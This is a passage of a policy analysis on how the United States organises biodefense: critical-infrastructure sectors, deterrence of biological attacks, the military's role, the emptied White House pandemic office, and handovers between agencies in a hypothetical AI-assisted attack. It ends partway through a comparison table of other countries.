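The main benefit would be better information sharing, because biotechnology companies would get their own council, through which the government could give them classified warnings. Since 2023 they have had only a supporting place in the health sector's council, and AI developers have no place in it. Companies also want to discuss their weaknesses in private. In March 2025, DHS abolished the legal framework for confidential meetings. *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026) reports that this caused a backlash from experts and operators. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes the replacement that CISA set up in July. According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, the new design would leave more room for open meetings, which may lead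 companies to disclose less.

The weak part of the proposal is its leadership structure. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues criticize the division of responsibility for biotechnology among DHS, HHS and the Department of War, with no body to integrate it, but then propose making the same three departments joint leads. No sector on the Congressional Research Service's list has more than two leads. If a cyberattack stopped a vaccine factory during an outbreak, DHS would see a computer problem, HHS a drug shortage and the Department of War a threat to its troops, and each could expect another to take charge. DHS is also short of staff for new work. McKay (2026), in *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, reports that CISA, which is part of DHS, has lost about a third of its workforce.

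Some designs are simpler. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Protect Critical Biotechnology Infrastructure* recommends covering biotechnology under the existing sectors. DHS would produce a plan within 45 days and finish the work in under a year. MITRE (2022), a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, suggested putting biological manufacturing in the critical manufacturing sector and naming the supply of drug ingredients a national critical function.

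The commission's design is the better starting point because it is quick and needs no new bureaucracy. HHS alone should lead on medical biotechnology, while DHS advises on cyberattacks and the military states its needs. HHS should also invite AI developers and DNA suppliers to join the health council. If Congress still wants a separate sector, it should name one lead agency in the statute.

### AI and repeated attacks

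AI changes most of this work very little. A fumigation crew does the same job whether or not a chatbot helped the attacker, and a farmer needs the same compensation. Software may help choose where to take samples or predict drug shortages, but it can't decide how much contamination residents should accept. If an attacker used a newly designed organism, laboratories would have to find out how long it survives on surfaces before anyone could set a standard for reopening.

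The larger concern is that attacks may come more often. Recovery plans generally assume that the event is over, but if AI lets more people attempt an attack, or lets one person plan the next one faster, a second could come before the country has recovered from the first. No study has shown that this will happen.

Slow recovery would make repeated attacks much more damaging. The average number of buildings closed at any time is the rate of attacks multiplied by the length of each closure. Two attacks a year, each closing a building for Brentwood's 26 months, would eventually keep an average of more than four buildings closed at once. Cutting each closure to three months would reduce that average to 0.5. Stockpiles also have to be refilled faster than attacks empty them.

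Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that fast recovery, like preparedness, would deter attacks. This is plausible for a government that wants to delay an army or damage an economy, but much less so for someone who simply wants to kill people. Their plan for resilience concentrates on biological data, response teams, foreign partners and the drug industry, and includes little on cleaning buildings or paying victims. A contract that keeps fumigation equipment and trained crews ready in several regions would do more to shorten closures after the next attack.

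## Should deliberate attacks have institutions separate from natural epidemics?

Most of the work against biological attacks should stay with the institutions that handle natural epidemics, but preventing attacks, identifying attackers and deterring them need their own staff. The United States has officially treated the two threats together only since 2018, when a national strategy first brought natural outbreaks into a coordinated biodefense effort, according to ASPR. In February 2026 Nabi, a physician who also writes on national security, argued that AI had made this approach dangerous.

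### The case for separation

Nabi's argument has four steps:

1. The same institutions can deal with natural and deliberate threats as long as the two behave alike. They once did, because similar evolutionary limits applied to both.
2. AI ends the likeness. A designer can aim at the defences themselves, with an agent that genomic surveillance does not recognise or that resists the drugs in the stockpile.
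3. Epidemics take the money. Hospital surveillance and stocks of antivirals crowd out work that matters only against an attacker, such as tracking unusual equipment purchases, monitoring DNA orders and forensic genomics.
4. The government should therefore stop treating attacks as a kind of epidemic, and give attack-specific work its own powers and funds.

Nabi overstates the second step, on which the rest of the argument depends. Nabi writes that adversaries can already design agents to evade surveillance, but also accepts that current design tools cannot create a pandemic pathogen from scratch. An agent with genes unlike anything known would have to be created from scratch. The AI-designed phages, the nearest published work, started from a known virus. Even a wholly new agent would make people ill, and a doctor who saw ten young adults with unexplained pneumonia could raise the alarm without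 a matching genetic sequence.

Evasion is not new either. Soviet scientists bred antibiotic-resistant weapons strains decades before AI could help, and natural variants of the COVID-19 virus escaped every authorised antibody drug. The White House's 2022 plan allows for unfamiliar pathogens. It calls for a test that needs no known target, ready within twelve hours and able to handle thousands of samples on the first day, and for drugs that treat severe illness whatever the cause. Nabi's argument is stronger for prototype vaccines, because a designer could defeat them by changing the feature they target.

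The evidence for the third step is weak. Nabi puts pandemic preparedness spending at about $20 billion in fiscal year 2024, but that figure appears to be a request from President Biden that Congress did not fund, so it does not measure what the health agencies had to spend. Nabi compares it with $735 million for CDC's emergency preparedness programme and calls that "less than 3 percent" of the total, but it is 3.7%. The programme is also an odd example of neglected work on deliberate attacks, since it funds state health departments to prepare for emergencies of every kind.

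In the national stockpile, preparation for deliberate attacks has crowded out preparation for natural epidemics. Anthrax vaccine took nearly half the budget for years while respirators were scarce. Something similar may have happened in research. In 2005, more than 700 microbiologists complained in an open letter to NIH that grants for studying a handful of likely weapons agents had risen about fifteenfold since the late 1990s, while grants for other disease-causing microbes had fallen by 27%. NIH replied that the biodefense money had been added to its budget rather than taken from other research.

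Nabi is also wrong that the 2022 strategy contains no discussion of attribution and that it acknowledges weapons programmes in Russia, North Korea, China and Iran. The White House plan makes HHS and the FBI the leads for improving "forensics and attribution", and lists attribution among the purposes of the one-week assessment of a new threat. It also has the State and Defense departments help foreign partners attribute attacks and work with the FBI to strengthen the UN's investigation mechanism. The plan refers only to "multiple nations" with clandestine programmes, while the State Department's arms control reports name the four countries.

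One of the strategy's objectives is to "hold perpetrators accountable", but the plan's response section has no action for doing so, and a complaint limited to that gap would have been fair.

Two of Nabi's other points are now out of date, because the November policy has tightened DNA screening and the DHS office that Nabi wanted to enforce screening has closed.

Nabi's proposals are much narrower than the critique of the all-hazards approach, and all of them concern prevention: evaluating design tools, enforcing DNA screening, building a federal service that suppliers could query about an order in real time, and funding CAISI. Nabi wants to use existing agencies and does not propose a second vaccine programme or a second disease surveillance network. Someone who rejects the critique could still accept most of the proposals.

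### The all-hazards reply

The White House says it addresses deliberate attacks and natural epidemics together to make the most efficient use of the country's biodefense assets. A stronger reason is that separate institutions would first have to agree which of them should handle an outbreak.

In the autumn of 1984, 751 people in The Dalles, Oregon, caught salmonella after eating at local restaurants. Followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh had contaminated salad bars to test a plan to keep voters at home during a county election. Health officials blamed poor hygiene among food handlers. The attack became known about a year later, after Rajneesh publicly accused some of his followers.

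The case supports both shared and separate institutions. The patients got suitable care from people who had misjudged the cause, so separate clinics and laboratories would have been pointless. But the health investigators missed a crime, and it would have helped to have someone whose job was to suspect one.

Capacity that people use every winter also stays in better condition. A laboratory that sequences influenza all year has trained staff and fresh supplies, and its faults have already been found. Programmes designed only for attacks have a poorer record. BioWatch has never been shown to work, and a 2003 campaign to vaccinate up to 500,000 health workers against smallpox reached only about 40,000. Many of those who declined doubted that an attack was coming and worried about side effects.

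The weakness of the all-hazards approach is that everyday work tends to displace preparation for deliberate attacks. A health department dealing with a measles outbreak will postpone its exercise simulating a second release of plague. Each postponement is probably right, but after ten years the department has never held the exercise. A combined budget hides this because it doesn't show how much of an "all-hazards" grant was spent preparing for an attack.

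### What to share and what to separate

As a practical rule, countries should use the same capability for attacks and epidemics if an ordinary epidemic would exercise it. Work that involves an opponent, or that nobody needs in a normal year, requires dedicated staff.

| Function | Shared with epidemic work | Dedicated staff | Why the dedicated part differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Laboratory safety | Testing AI models, checking DNA orders, investigating plots | Staff must anticipate people who are trying to get round the rules |
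| Detection | Clinics, laboratories, sewage testing | Intelligence on people and purchases | It needs secrecy, and patients may avoid a health agency that spies |
| Attribution | Patient interviews, sequencing | Criminal investigation and forensic laboratory | The evidence may have to satisfy a court |
| Containment | Isolation, contact tracing, clean indoor air | A small team planning for further releases | A natural virus does not choose its next city |
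| Countermeasures | Factories, trials, respirators, adaptable vaccines | Stocks against smallpox and anthrax | They have almost no ordinary use |
| Recovery | Patient care, essential services, supplies | Crews who can remove spores from buildings | Most epidemics leave little to clean |
| Deterrence | Public evidence that the shared system works | Diplomats, military planners and intelligence analysts | Only a person can be deterred |

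Staff dedicated to deliberate attacks can work within existing agencies. CDC and USDA already run the select agent programme through specialist units, though both agencies mostly do other work. Such units need their own budget lines, or their agencies will divert their staff and money to natural outbreaks such as measles. They also need regular tests in which colleagues play the attacker, because staff may go a whole career without seeing a real attack.

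### Can a country deter a biological attack?

Strategists have long distinguished deterrence by punishment, which threatens the attacker with retaliation, from deterrence by denial, which persuades the attacker that the attempt will fail. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues advocate deterrence by resilience, in which the attacker expects the country to limit the damage and recover so quickly that the attack achieves little.

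A simple inequality shows what each method changes. An attacker who weighs gains against costs will go ahead if

*p* × *B* > *q* × *C* + *K*

*p* is the chance that the attack works, and *B* is what the attacker gains from success. *C* is what the attacker loses if punished, *q* is the chance of punishment, and *K* is the cost of preparing the attack. Harsher punishment raises *C*, and good attribution raises *q*. Denial lowers *p* or raises *K*, and resilience lowers *B*. If a government thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, a threatened loss weighs a tenth as much as a certain one, so threats deter little without attribution.

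Pentagon officials put the most emphasis on punishment. Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary responsible for nuclear deterrence and for chemical and biological defence, said in March 2026 that those who use biological weapons "will regret their choice" (Tune, 2026, *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*). The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it would have to respond by other means, and Kadlec did not say which. His campaign also includes denial, and would train troops, help to secure materials and expertise abroad, and use AI to attribute attacks.

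Kadlec was speaking at the launch of the National Defense University's *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026), a study based on research, interviews and two workshops. It finds that the United States has no complete strategy for deterring biological weapons and that the Pentagon cannot deter them alone. The second finding is hard to dispute, because civilians run most of the hospitals, laboratories and factories needed to convince an attacker that an attack would fail.

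Others have argued for denial more directly. An article in War on the Rocks, written while the Pentagon was preparing its first review of biodefense, argued that denial would require reversing cuts to existing programmes but few significant new ones. Participants at a workshop described by CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected attackers to act covertly, which makes detection and attribution central. They also thought the necessary technologies were "largely available", though not yet joined into a system. That is optimistic, given that the best combined software in the FELIX trials missed more than a quarter of engineered organisms.

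*Biodeterrence in an Era of Convergent Threats* (Giordano, 2026) calls for a dedicated Department of War strategy and would extend "biodeterrence" to any hostile act meant to cause biological harm, including harm from explosives and radiation. That definition is too broad, because nearly every weapon harms bodies. A strategy based on it would give no guidance on whether to spend money on vaccines or bomb shelters.

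Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that punishment and denial are increasingly insufficient to deter attacks because AI and cheaper biotechnology spread dangerous capabilities to more people. Their alternative, resilience, overlaps with both, since it includes prevention, which is a form of denial, and attribution, which makes punishment possible. It adds the promise of a quick recovery. No biological attacker is known to have given up because the target was resilient, though successful deterrence would leave little evidence.

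### Which attackers would listen?

States are the most promising audience for deterrence because they have territory, leaders and trade to lose, and a contagious weapon could come back to their own people. Nabi draws on the scholar Michelle Bentley's work on the taboo against biological weapons, and notes that the Soviet Union never used the weapons from its huge programme in military operations. Fear of retaliation, fear of infection or the taboo could each explain that. But none of them stopped the Soviet government from building the programme in breach of a treaty it had signed.

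Resilience might do most to deter a state that hoped to delay an army before a war. If ports and bases could keep working, an attack would cause too little delay to be worth the risk.

A group that holds territory or depends on a foreign sponsor can be threatened through either. But the threat of punishment did not deter Aum Shinrikyo, which expected the end of the world. Its attempts with anthrax and botulinum toxin failed, and in 1995 it killed thirteen people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. Making biological attacks less likely to succeed may therefore lead a determined group to use another weapon, which is still a gain if that weapon cannot spread from person to person.

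Threats have the least effect on individuals who want mass death, especially those who expect to die themselves. For them, *B* is the number of deaths rather than a political advantage. Better hospitals and faster vaccines would reduce that number, but a person willing to kill a hundred people may still attack even if those measures would save ten thousand others. Restricting materials and catching plots early would do more, because these measures stop the attempt whether or not the person is deterred.

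An attacker might want a strong response. The Justice Department suggested that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters partly to revive support for an anthrax vaccine he had worked on. No court tested that theory, but biodefense funding rose sharply after the attacks.

### The military's own plans

The Department of Defense's *2023 Biodefense Posture Review* (2023), the first of its kind, set out reforms to prepare the department for biological threats through 2035 and created a council to coordinate its scattered programmes. Deborah Rosenblum, then a senior Pentagon official, said the whole joint force, not just specialist units, had to be able to fight through biological threats. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025) recommended repeating the review every four years.

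An update is coming, and Tune reports that the March event laid the groundwork for it. *Army turning to AI in its fight against biological threats* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Army officials spoke in October of an "imminent biodeterrent posture" from the defence secretary's office. It is unclear whether the update and the posture are the same document. The Atlantic Council's call to update the national strategy is still unanswered, so the military may settle its plans before the White House has decided what they should support.

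The Army published its own strategy in September, replacing one from 2021. The Army wants to be able to "deploy, fight, and win decisively in a bio-contested environment" by 2035, as Tucker (2026) reports in *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it*. Soldiers would have to keep moving and fighting while disease spreads among them or biological agents contaminate their surroundings. The strategy's foreword warns that adversaries see biological agents as a way to disrupt logistics and stop troops from deploying. The Army plans to use AI to combine medical, environmental, supply and intelligence data, with a person checking the analysis. Vincent reports no figures on how much earlier this would reveal an outbreak.

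Al Mauroni, a long-standing critic of exaggerated biological scenarios, attacks the strategy from the opposite side to Nabi, but both fear that a plan covering every kind of outbreak will neglect biological weapons. In *USANCA's Fever Dream to Manage Biodefense*, Mauroni (2026) complains that the strategy concentrates on pandemics and asks soldiers to "fight through" natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as weapons. He also doubts that Army leaders will put much time or money into it.

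For an army, the fear that a combined institution would neglect deliberate attacks is only partly justified. A commander whose troops are too ill to board a ship has the same problem whatever made them ill, so shared vaccines and disease surveillance make sense. Protective suits, vehicle decontamination and intelligence on enemy weapons need separate attention, and they can easily lose funding when the budget is flat.

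### The risk of a military lead

Other governments may mistake a large military programme for preparation to attack. The Biological Weapons Convention allows defensive research and has no inspectors, so governments judge one another partly by appearances. Alison Tamasi, one of the officials behind the Army strategy, told Vincent that it has no offensive purpose, but rival governments cannot check this. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of developing weapons in Ukrainian laboratories that had received help from the Pentagon's Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. The UN Security Council rejected Russia's call for an inquiry, which only China supported. Russia might have made the accusation whoever had paid for the help, but the Pentagon's money made it easier to believe. Kadlec's campaign also relies on the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme for its work abroad.

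Security work can also damage trust in public health. In 2011 the CIA used a fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan to search for Osama bin Laden. Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann estimated in 2022 that, after the ruse became known, child vaccination rates fell by 23–39% in districts with strong support for Islamist parties, compared with other districts. Although the campaign was espionage rather than biodefense, parents who suspect a hidden purpose may refuse genuine vaccines.

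Money is the more immediate concern. Mauroni cites press reports that NIH first considered moving $1.9 billion to the Pentagon's chemical and biological defence programme, then settled on about $700 million, less than 2% of NIH's budget. But the health and defence departments already had an arrangement to develop countermeasures together, and Mauroni sees no good reason for the military to manage research on pandemic influenza. The transfer could be worthwhile if military contracting gets products to patients sooner. If it mainly takes money from civilian laboratories, it weakens the system that would treat everyone, including soldiers' families.

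The Pentagon should therefore lead on protecting its own forces and planning retaliation, and otherwise support civilian agencies. It could lower the risk of alarming other governments by publishing the purpose and budget of its defensive research and inviting foreign scientists to visit laboratories whose work is not secret. Some threat research has to stay secret, so independent scientists with security clearances should check that each secret project has a defensive purpose.

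## Who should lead the whole system?

Under the 2022 strategy, the president's national security adviser oversees American biodefense. In practice, the White House splits the job among three councils and a pandemic office that restarted in July 2026 with one official. It is unclear who would settle a dispute between the FBI and the health department on the first day of an attack.

### A committee, an adviser and an office

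The first strategy, in 2018, came with a steering committee of department heads chaired by the health secretary. HHS managed the work but could not make the Pentagon or USDA spend anything. HSToday's *New National Biodefense Strategy Lays Out Steps for Agencies* quotes GAO's finding of a "lack of clarity about decision-making processes, roles, and responsibilities", which was part of the reason GAO warned in February 2020 that the arrangement might fail. Budgets were the hardest part, because no written process settled which department would pay to close a gap in defences that several shared.

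The US response to COVID-19 began under HHS but had three leads in under two months. Health Secretary Alex Azar led the coronavirus task force from late January 2020, the vice president replaced him on 26 February, and FEMA took over operations in mid-March.

President Biden moved oversight of biodefense to the national security adviser in October 2022. His memorandum also told departments to prioritize biodefense in their budgets and to rehearse for biological incidents. The adviser works closely with the president and sees intelligence that HHS often does not. But any president can revoke the memorandum.

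In December 2022, Congress created a more durable body, the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR). STAT News' *Pandemic response gets a permanent new home at the White House* (2023) describes an office with up to 25 staff and a director appointed by the president, meant to end the habit of naming a new "czar" for each outbreak. OPPR opened in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general. His deputy, Nikki Romanik, writes in Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* that it led the domestic response to bird flu and mapped federal spending on medical countermeasures to find gaps. Romanik is defending her own office, but nobody could divide the cost of filling a gap without that kind of spending map.

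The White House now had one team for pandemics and another, on the National Security Council (NSC), for biosecurity.

### How the office emptied

TIME counted 18 people at the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) in January 2025. Fourteen were career staff, several of them on loan from other agencies and due to return, so the office could lose them without dismissing anyone. Six people were left when President Trump took office, and the last of them had gone by the end of June.

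Accounts differ on which team was led by Gerald Parker, the biosecurity expert the new administration brought in. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reports that he led OPPR. According to Romanik, he led the NSC's biosecurity directorate, and the OPPR appointment never went through, although the press had reported it. Romanik's version is more likely because Romanik knew the office from inside and explains how the mistake arose. Parker resigned in July 2025, after which both OPPR and the directorate were empty.

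The Washington Post examined the losses in August 2026. Its story, republished by the Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, reports that the White House had a team of as many as 30 people at the end of the Biden administration, but at times since then has had nobody working only on biosecurity. The people who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND and two CIA staffers with little background in the field. The figures come from former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not address the Post's questions about staffing.

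The Atlantic Council, where the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense is based, replied in September that a reorganisation does not in itself reduce preparedness. It pointed out that the administration had moved pandemic work into the NSC, alongside the rest of biodefense, which ended an awkward division between the two.

The two accounts are compatible, since the Atlantic Council describes where the responsibility went and the Post describes how many people were there to carry it out. The Atlantic Council accepts the Post's staff numbers and wants the NSC to hire more people. In 2025 the White House merged the duties of two teams but did not keep the teams themselves, though merging them is a reasonable idea.

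In early July 2026, the White House restored part of the structure in response to a fast-growing Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It borrowed Sara Brenner from HHS to lead OPPR and put Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist, in charge of "bioresponse" at the NSC. Former officials told NOTUS that both were capable, but that nobody could run OPPR as an "army of one". A White House spokesperson said that the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were handling pandemic preparedness together.

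Even that recovery may not last. On 30 November, Health Secretary Kennedy chose Brenner as acting head of the Food and Drug Administration (ABC News, *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner*, 2026). CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post* reports that the FDA has also had repeated changes of leadership, so the new job is unlikely to leave her much time for a second one. It is unclear who runs OPPR now.

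### Plans and money without an owner

No new national biodefense strategy appears to have replaced the 2022 one, and it is unclear which response plan is in force. OPPR spent much of its short existence writing a playbook for outbreaks, which went to the NSC when the office closed. One former official thinks the NSC has retrieved it but doesn't know how closely anyone follows it. In July, the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) filed Freedom of Information Act requests to find out which plans the government is using. Governors should be able to get this information without filing a records request.

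In August Politico reported that the White House was starting a biosecurity initiative with its cybersecurity office and a senior HHS official. Neither the office nor the official seems to have announced a result by early December. The DNA screening policy came out in November, but nothing public connects it to the initiative. Choosing a cybersecurity office makes some sense because it already deals with AI companies, but it would need to get nearly all its biology expertise from elsewhere.

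The same lack of ownership affects biodefense budgets. The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, found that biodefense spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in Trump's first year, and that the administration proposed further cuts. It also complained that reorganisations had made the budget harder to follow. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the think tank concluded that the administration's funding requests did not match its rhetoric.

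A slight fall in federal biodefense spending may hide the loss of the entire White House coordinating team, because coordinators are cheap. If 30 specialists each cost $250,000 a year, the team costs $7.5 million, about a fifth of what the government offers local agencies to run BioWatch.

### Three Ebola outbreaks

The government reacted quickly to Ebola in 2026 without White House staff, which is the strongest argument against worrying about their absence. *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF, compares that response with the responses to the two largest earlier outbreaks.

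| Outbreak | White House coordination | Main agencies | CDC emergency centre opened | Early US money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Africa, 2014 | Coordinator appointed in October, seven months after the first confirmed cases | USAID, CDC | After 110 days | $21 million in about six months |
| Congo, 2018 | None; the NSC had disbanded its health security team in May | USAID, CDC | After 10 months | $98 million in about a year |
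| Congo and Uganda, 2026 | None at first; an NSC director from July | State Department, CDC | After 2 days | $375 million pledged in about two months |

Agencies can open an emergency centre and find money without a White House coordinator, but it is less clear that they can run the rest of the response well. By 25 July the 2026 outbreak had already caused 3,200 reported cases and 1,405 deaths, partly because the virus has no vaccine and there is a war in the region. John Lowe, who co-leads the network of American hospitals equipped for Ebola, told NOTUS that agencies were talking to each other but without enough structure. In 2014 the White House first asked HHS to coordinate, and appointed its own coordinator only after Americans had become infected.

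None of the three outbreaks was an attack on the United States. An attack would involve the FBI, the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and fifty governors, which would create many more disputes that no single agency could settle.

### Five ways to organise it

| Model | Control of money | Intelligence | Science | Survives a new president? | Answers to Congress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security adviser | Influence over the president's budget request, but no funds | Full access | Borrowed | The post does; its biology staff may not | Weakly: no Senate vote, and advisers rarely testify |
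| White House office | Advice only, as OPPR stands | Depends on clearances and the NSC | A small expert team | OPPR's name did; its staff did not | Partly: Congress created it, but the Senate does not confirm the director |
| Lead department (HHS) | Its own budget | Limited | Strongest | Yes | Yes |
| New biosecurity agency | Its own budget | It would have to build access | Mostly taken from other agencies | Probably | Yes |
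| Network with fixed rules | Each agency keeps its own | Only what the rules make agencies share | Stays where it is | Yes, if the rules are in law | Agency by agency |

The Atlantic Council wants the national security adviser in charge. The adviser can get an answer from a cabinet secretary at any hour, which no one at HHS can count on, but also has wars to deal with. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* currently lists Marco Rubio as both national security adviser and secretary of state. The State Department leads the Ebola response abroad, so if it fell out with HHS, Rubio would have to settle a dispute involving his own department.

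HHS has the opposite strengths. It has CDC, NIH and most of the doctors, and it can call on outside specialists. ASPR's *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation’s Health Preparedness* (2026) invites applications for its 13-member biodefense board, which advises on biotechnology and genetic engineering as well as ordinary emergencies. But HHS had the lead in 2018 and failed to move other departments' money. In January 2022 GAO added HHS's leadership of public health emergencies to its list of high-risk government programmes. Putting HHS back in charge with the same powers would probably produce the same result.

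A new agency is attractive because biosecurity would be its main job, but it would spend its first years moving offices and arguing over staff, as the Department of Homeland Security did after Congress assembled it from 22 agencies in 2003. Creating the agency by statute would not guarantee its survival, as the closure of the DHS office for weapons of mass destruction shows. A more modest proposal, published in the Republic of Agora, would create a biosafety and biosecurity capability inside the Commerce Department and leave ASPR and the national stockpile in place. This arrangement would suit regulating DNA suppliers and AI models, but Commerce could not direct the response to an outbreak.

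Fixed rules are the option most likely to work when a post is empty. A rule that the FBI must call CDC within a day applies no matter who is president. But rules cannot cover every dispute, and one former official told NOTUS that agencies sometimes need somebody to "break the tie and say who's in charge".

The best arrangement would combine fixed rules with a stronger OPPR. Its director should also run the NSC's biodefense staff, which would end the division the Atlantic Council objects to while keeping the office Congress created. The Senate should confirm the director, and Congress should be able to call the director to testify. Each department would keep its present job. Disputes the director could not settle would go to the national security adviser and then, if necessary, to the president.

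The director would also need some power over budgets. There is a precedent in the White House drug policy office, whose director reviews every department's drug-control budget and certifies whether it is adequate. In 1997 Barry McCaffrey, then the office's director, refused to certify the Pentagon's. A refusal makes a department defend its budget in public, although it does not move any money.

A weakness of this design is that the law already required OPPR in 2025, and the White House let it empty anyway. Senate confirmation could make vacancies longer, and no statute can make a president listen to an official he distrusts. Congress could at least have the head of ASPR take over the director's duties automatically if the post were vacant for 30 days, with the necessary clearances arranged beforehand.

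### Deciding before the alarm

Even a well-staffed office can hesitate when the first evidence is limited. Panjabi, who handled biological threats on Biden's NSC staff, describes a night in 2023 when H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. A pandemic would have required committing billions of dollars to vaccines within days.

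Panjabi told him to wait. His team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases. The rule prevented a false alarm and would also have made a real one harder to dismiss.

As in this example, a good trigger needs something observable, a person who checks it and an action that follows. Sustained spread between people is the right test for influenza, but anthrax would never meet it, however many people had inhaled the spores. A country therefore needs a separate trigger for illness that does not spread between people, such as two unexplained cases of inhaled anthrax in the same week.

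Panjabi proposes three signs to watch for in AI. The first is a person without advanced training using AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert. The second is someone ordering an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier or running it through an automated laboratory. The third is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires.

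These signs are sensible to watch, but they are not yet triggers in the sense of his Cambodian story, because he does not specify who must do what the day after one appears. He pairs them with standing safeguards, namely independent testing of models, watermarks for design tools, and wider screening. A government should have all of these in place before anything happens.

They also need numerical thresholds. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI did somewhat better at growing cells. Officials could say that the first sign had appeared or that the difference might be chance, depending on whether they wanted to act. A usable version might require a controlled trial in which novices with AI complete twice as many of the core tasks as novices without it, in a sample large enough to rule out chance. If that happened, CAISI would have 30 days to retest the leading models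 and report to the White House and Congress.

The DNA order is easier to use as a trigger, provided officials drop the words "AI-generated". A supplier usually cannot tell who or what designed a sequence, and should report a dangerous order to the FBI regardless.

NTI reached a similar conclusion about early action after an exercise with the Munich Security Conference in March 2021. The scenario was an attack with an engineered monkeypox virus, and the resulting report called for national triggers that start a response before the facts are certain. Countries that acted early in the scenario did much better, but the designers wrote that outcome in advance, so the exercise does not test whether early action works.

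### One attack, four handovers

Suppose an AI company notices a user asking for help with a respiratory virus while hiding the purpose. The company bans the account. No federal law requires it to report the user, so it may tell the FBI, CAISI, an acquaintance at the White House, or nobody.

If an AI company's warning about a user reaches the FBI, agents decide whether to look into it. They can begin a preliminary inquiry without evidence of a crime, and federal law on biological weapons gives them jurisdiction if they find one. But the warning may not reach the FBI if the company tells only CAISI, which tests models and has no investigators. Even if it does, agents may not see another report of a scientist behaving oddly as urgent. A simple rule would send every such report to one FBI desk, which would have a day to tell a named official at CDC which organism the user had asked about. CDC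 would not need the user's name.

**The cluster.** Three weeks later, nine people in one city have severe pneumonia and every routine test is negative. A doctor calls the local health department. Under state law, the state health officer decides whether to investigate and whether to invite CDC. The FBI has a suspect but doesn't know of any patients, and the health officials don't know about the suspect. Both usually wait for a confirmed crime or outbreak before they share information, and here they have neither. An unexplained cluster combined with an open warning about the same kind of organism should trigger a joint call that day.

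That call should be small. In TOPOFF, a national exercise in May 2000, officials responding to a simulated release of plague in Denver tried to make decisions in conference calls with 50 to 100 people, and the calls took hours. One named official each from the state, CDC, the FBI and OPPR would be enough to begin.

After another week, a laboratory sequences the virus and finds genetic material that does not seem to belong. CDC can identify what is making people ill, and the FBI can judge whether the threat is credible, but no law specifies who decides whether the organism was engineered, and laboratories may disagree. The White House would presumably have to make the "determination" that starts the 2022 plan's deadlines for tests and vaccines. If the OPPR post is vacant and the adviser is busy with a war, the response is most likely to stall at this step.

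Officials should base the determination on how severe the illness is and how it spreads between people. They should not wait to be certain whether the pathogen was engineered, because vaccine developers need its genome either way. Suspected engineering should separately trigger an order to preserve samples and a search of DNA suppliers' records. If the suspicion proved wrong, those steps would waste some staff time.

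By now the disease has spread to four states. Governors and state health officers decide whether to close schools and restrict gatherings. The health secretary and the president can each declare an emergency, and FEMA coordinates federal aid if the president uses the Stafford Act. The FBI still leads the criminal investigation. A governor who needs respirators could reasonably call HHS, FEMA or the White House.

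In 2019, HHS ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise in which 19 federal departments and agencies and 12 states responded to an imagined influenza pandemic that would kill 586,000 Americans. HHS found that it lacked clear authority and enough money to lead the federal response, and states did not know which agency to ask for help. The same confusion occurred a few months later, during the response to COVID-19. In Dark Winter, a smallpox exercise held in June 2001, former senior officials played the national leaders and Oklahoma's governor, Frank Keating, played himself. Participants argued over whether states or the federal government would control movement and scarce vaccine.

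A single federal phone number would solve the governor's problem. HHS should staff it from the first day and keep staffing it even if FEMA takes over the logistics. States could then keep calling the same number without having to track which agency is in the lead.

Small delays add up even when no single official is very slow. If infections double every four days and each of the last three handovers wastes two days, the response starts with nearly three times as many infections as it would have without those delays.

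Exercises are limited as evidence because the players know that an attack is coming and the writers decide which systems break. What exercises show about leadership deserves more trust than their death tolls, because exercises nearly twenty years apart found similar confusion about leadership, and the response to COVID-19 then confirmed it. Agencies have been poor at learning from exercises. GAO reported in 2021 that the main biodefense agencies did not routinely study the results of exercises and real incidents together to find the causes of repeated failures.

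None of these exercises began with a phone call from an AI company. The next national exercise should, and its organisers should leave the role of OPPR director unfilled for the first day to see who takes the call.

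## How do other countries divide the work?

The United Kingdom runs biological security from the centre of government and publishes a yearly account of what each department has done. In the European Union, national governments keep the power to contain outbreaks, while the Union circulates alerts, buys medical supplies and regulates AI developers. Chinese law puts a Communist Party body above all the ministries involved, but outsiders can see little of how this works in practice.

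| Question | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads? | Cabinet Office, with a named department for most goals | Each member state; the European Commission coordinates | The party's Central National Security Commission, with a coordinating group of ministries and the military |
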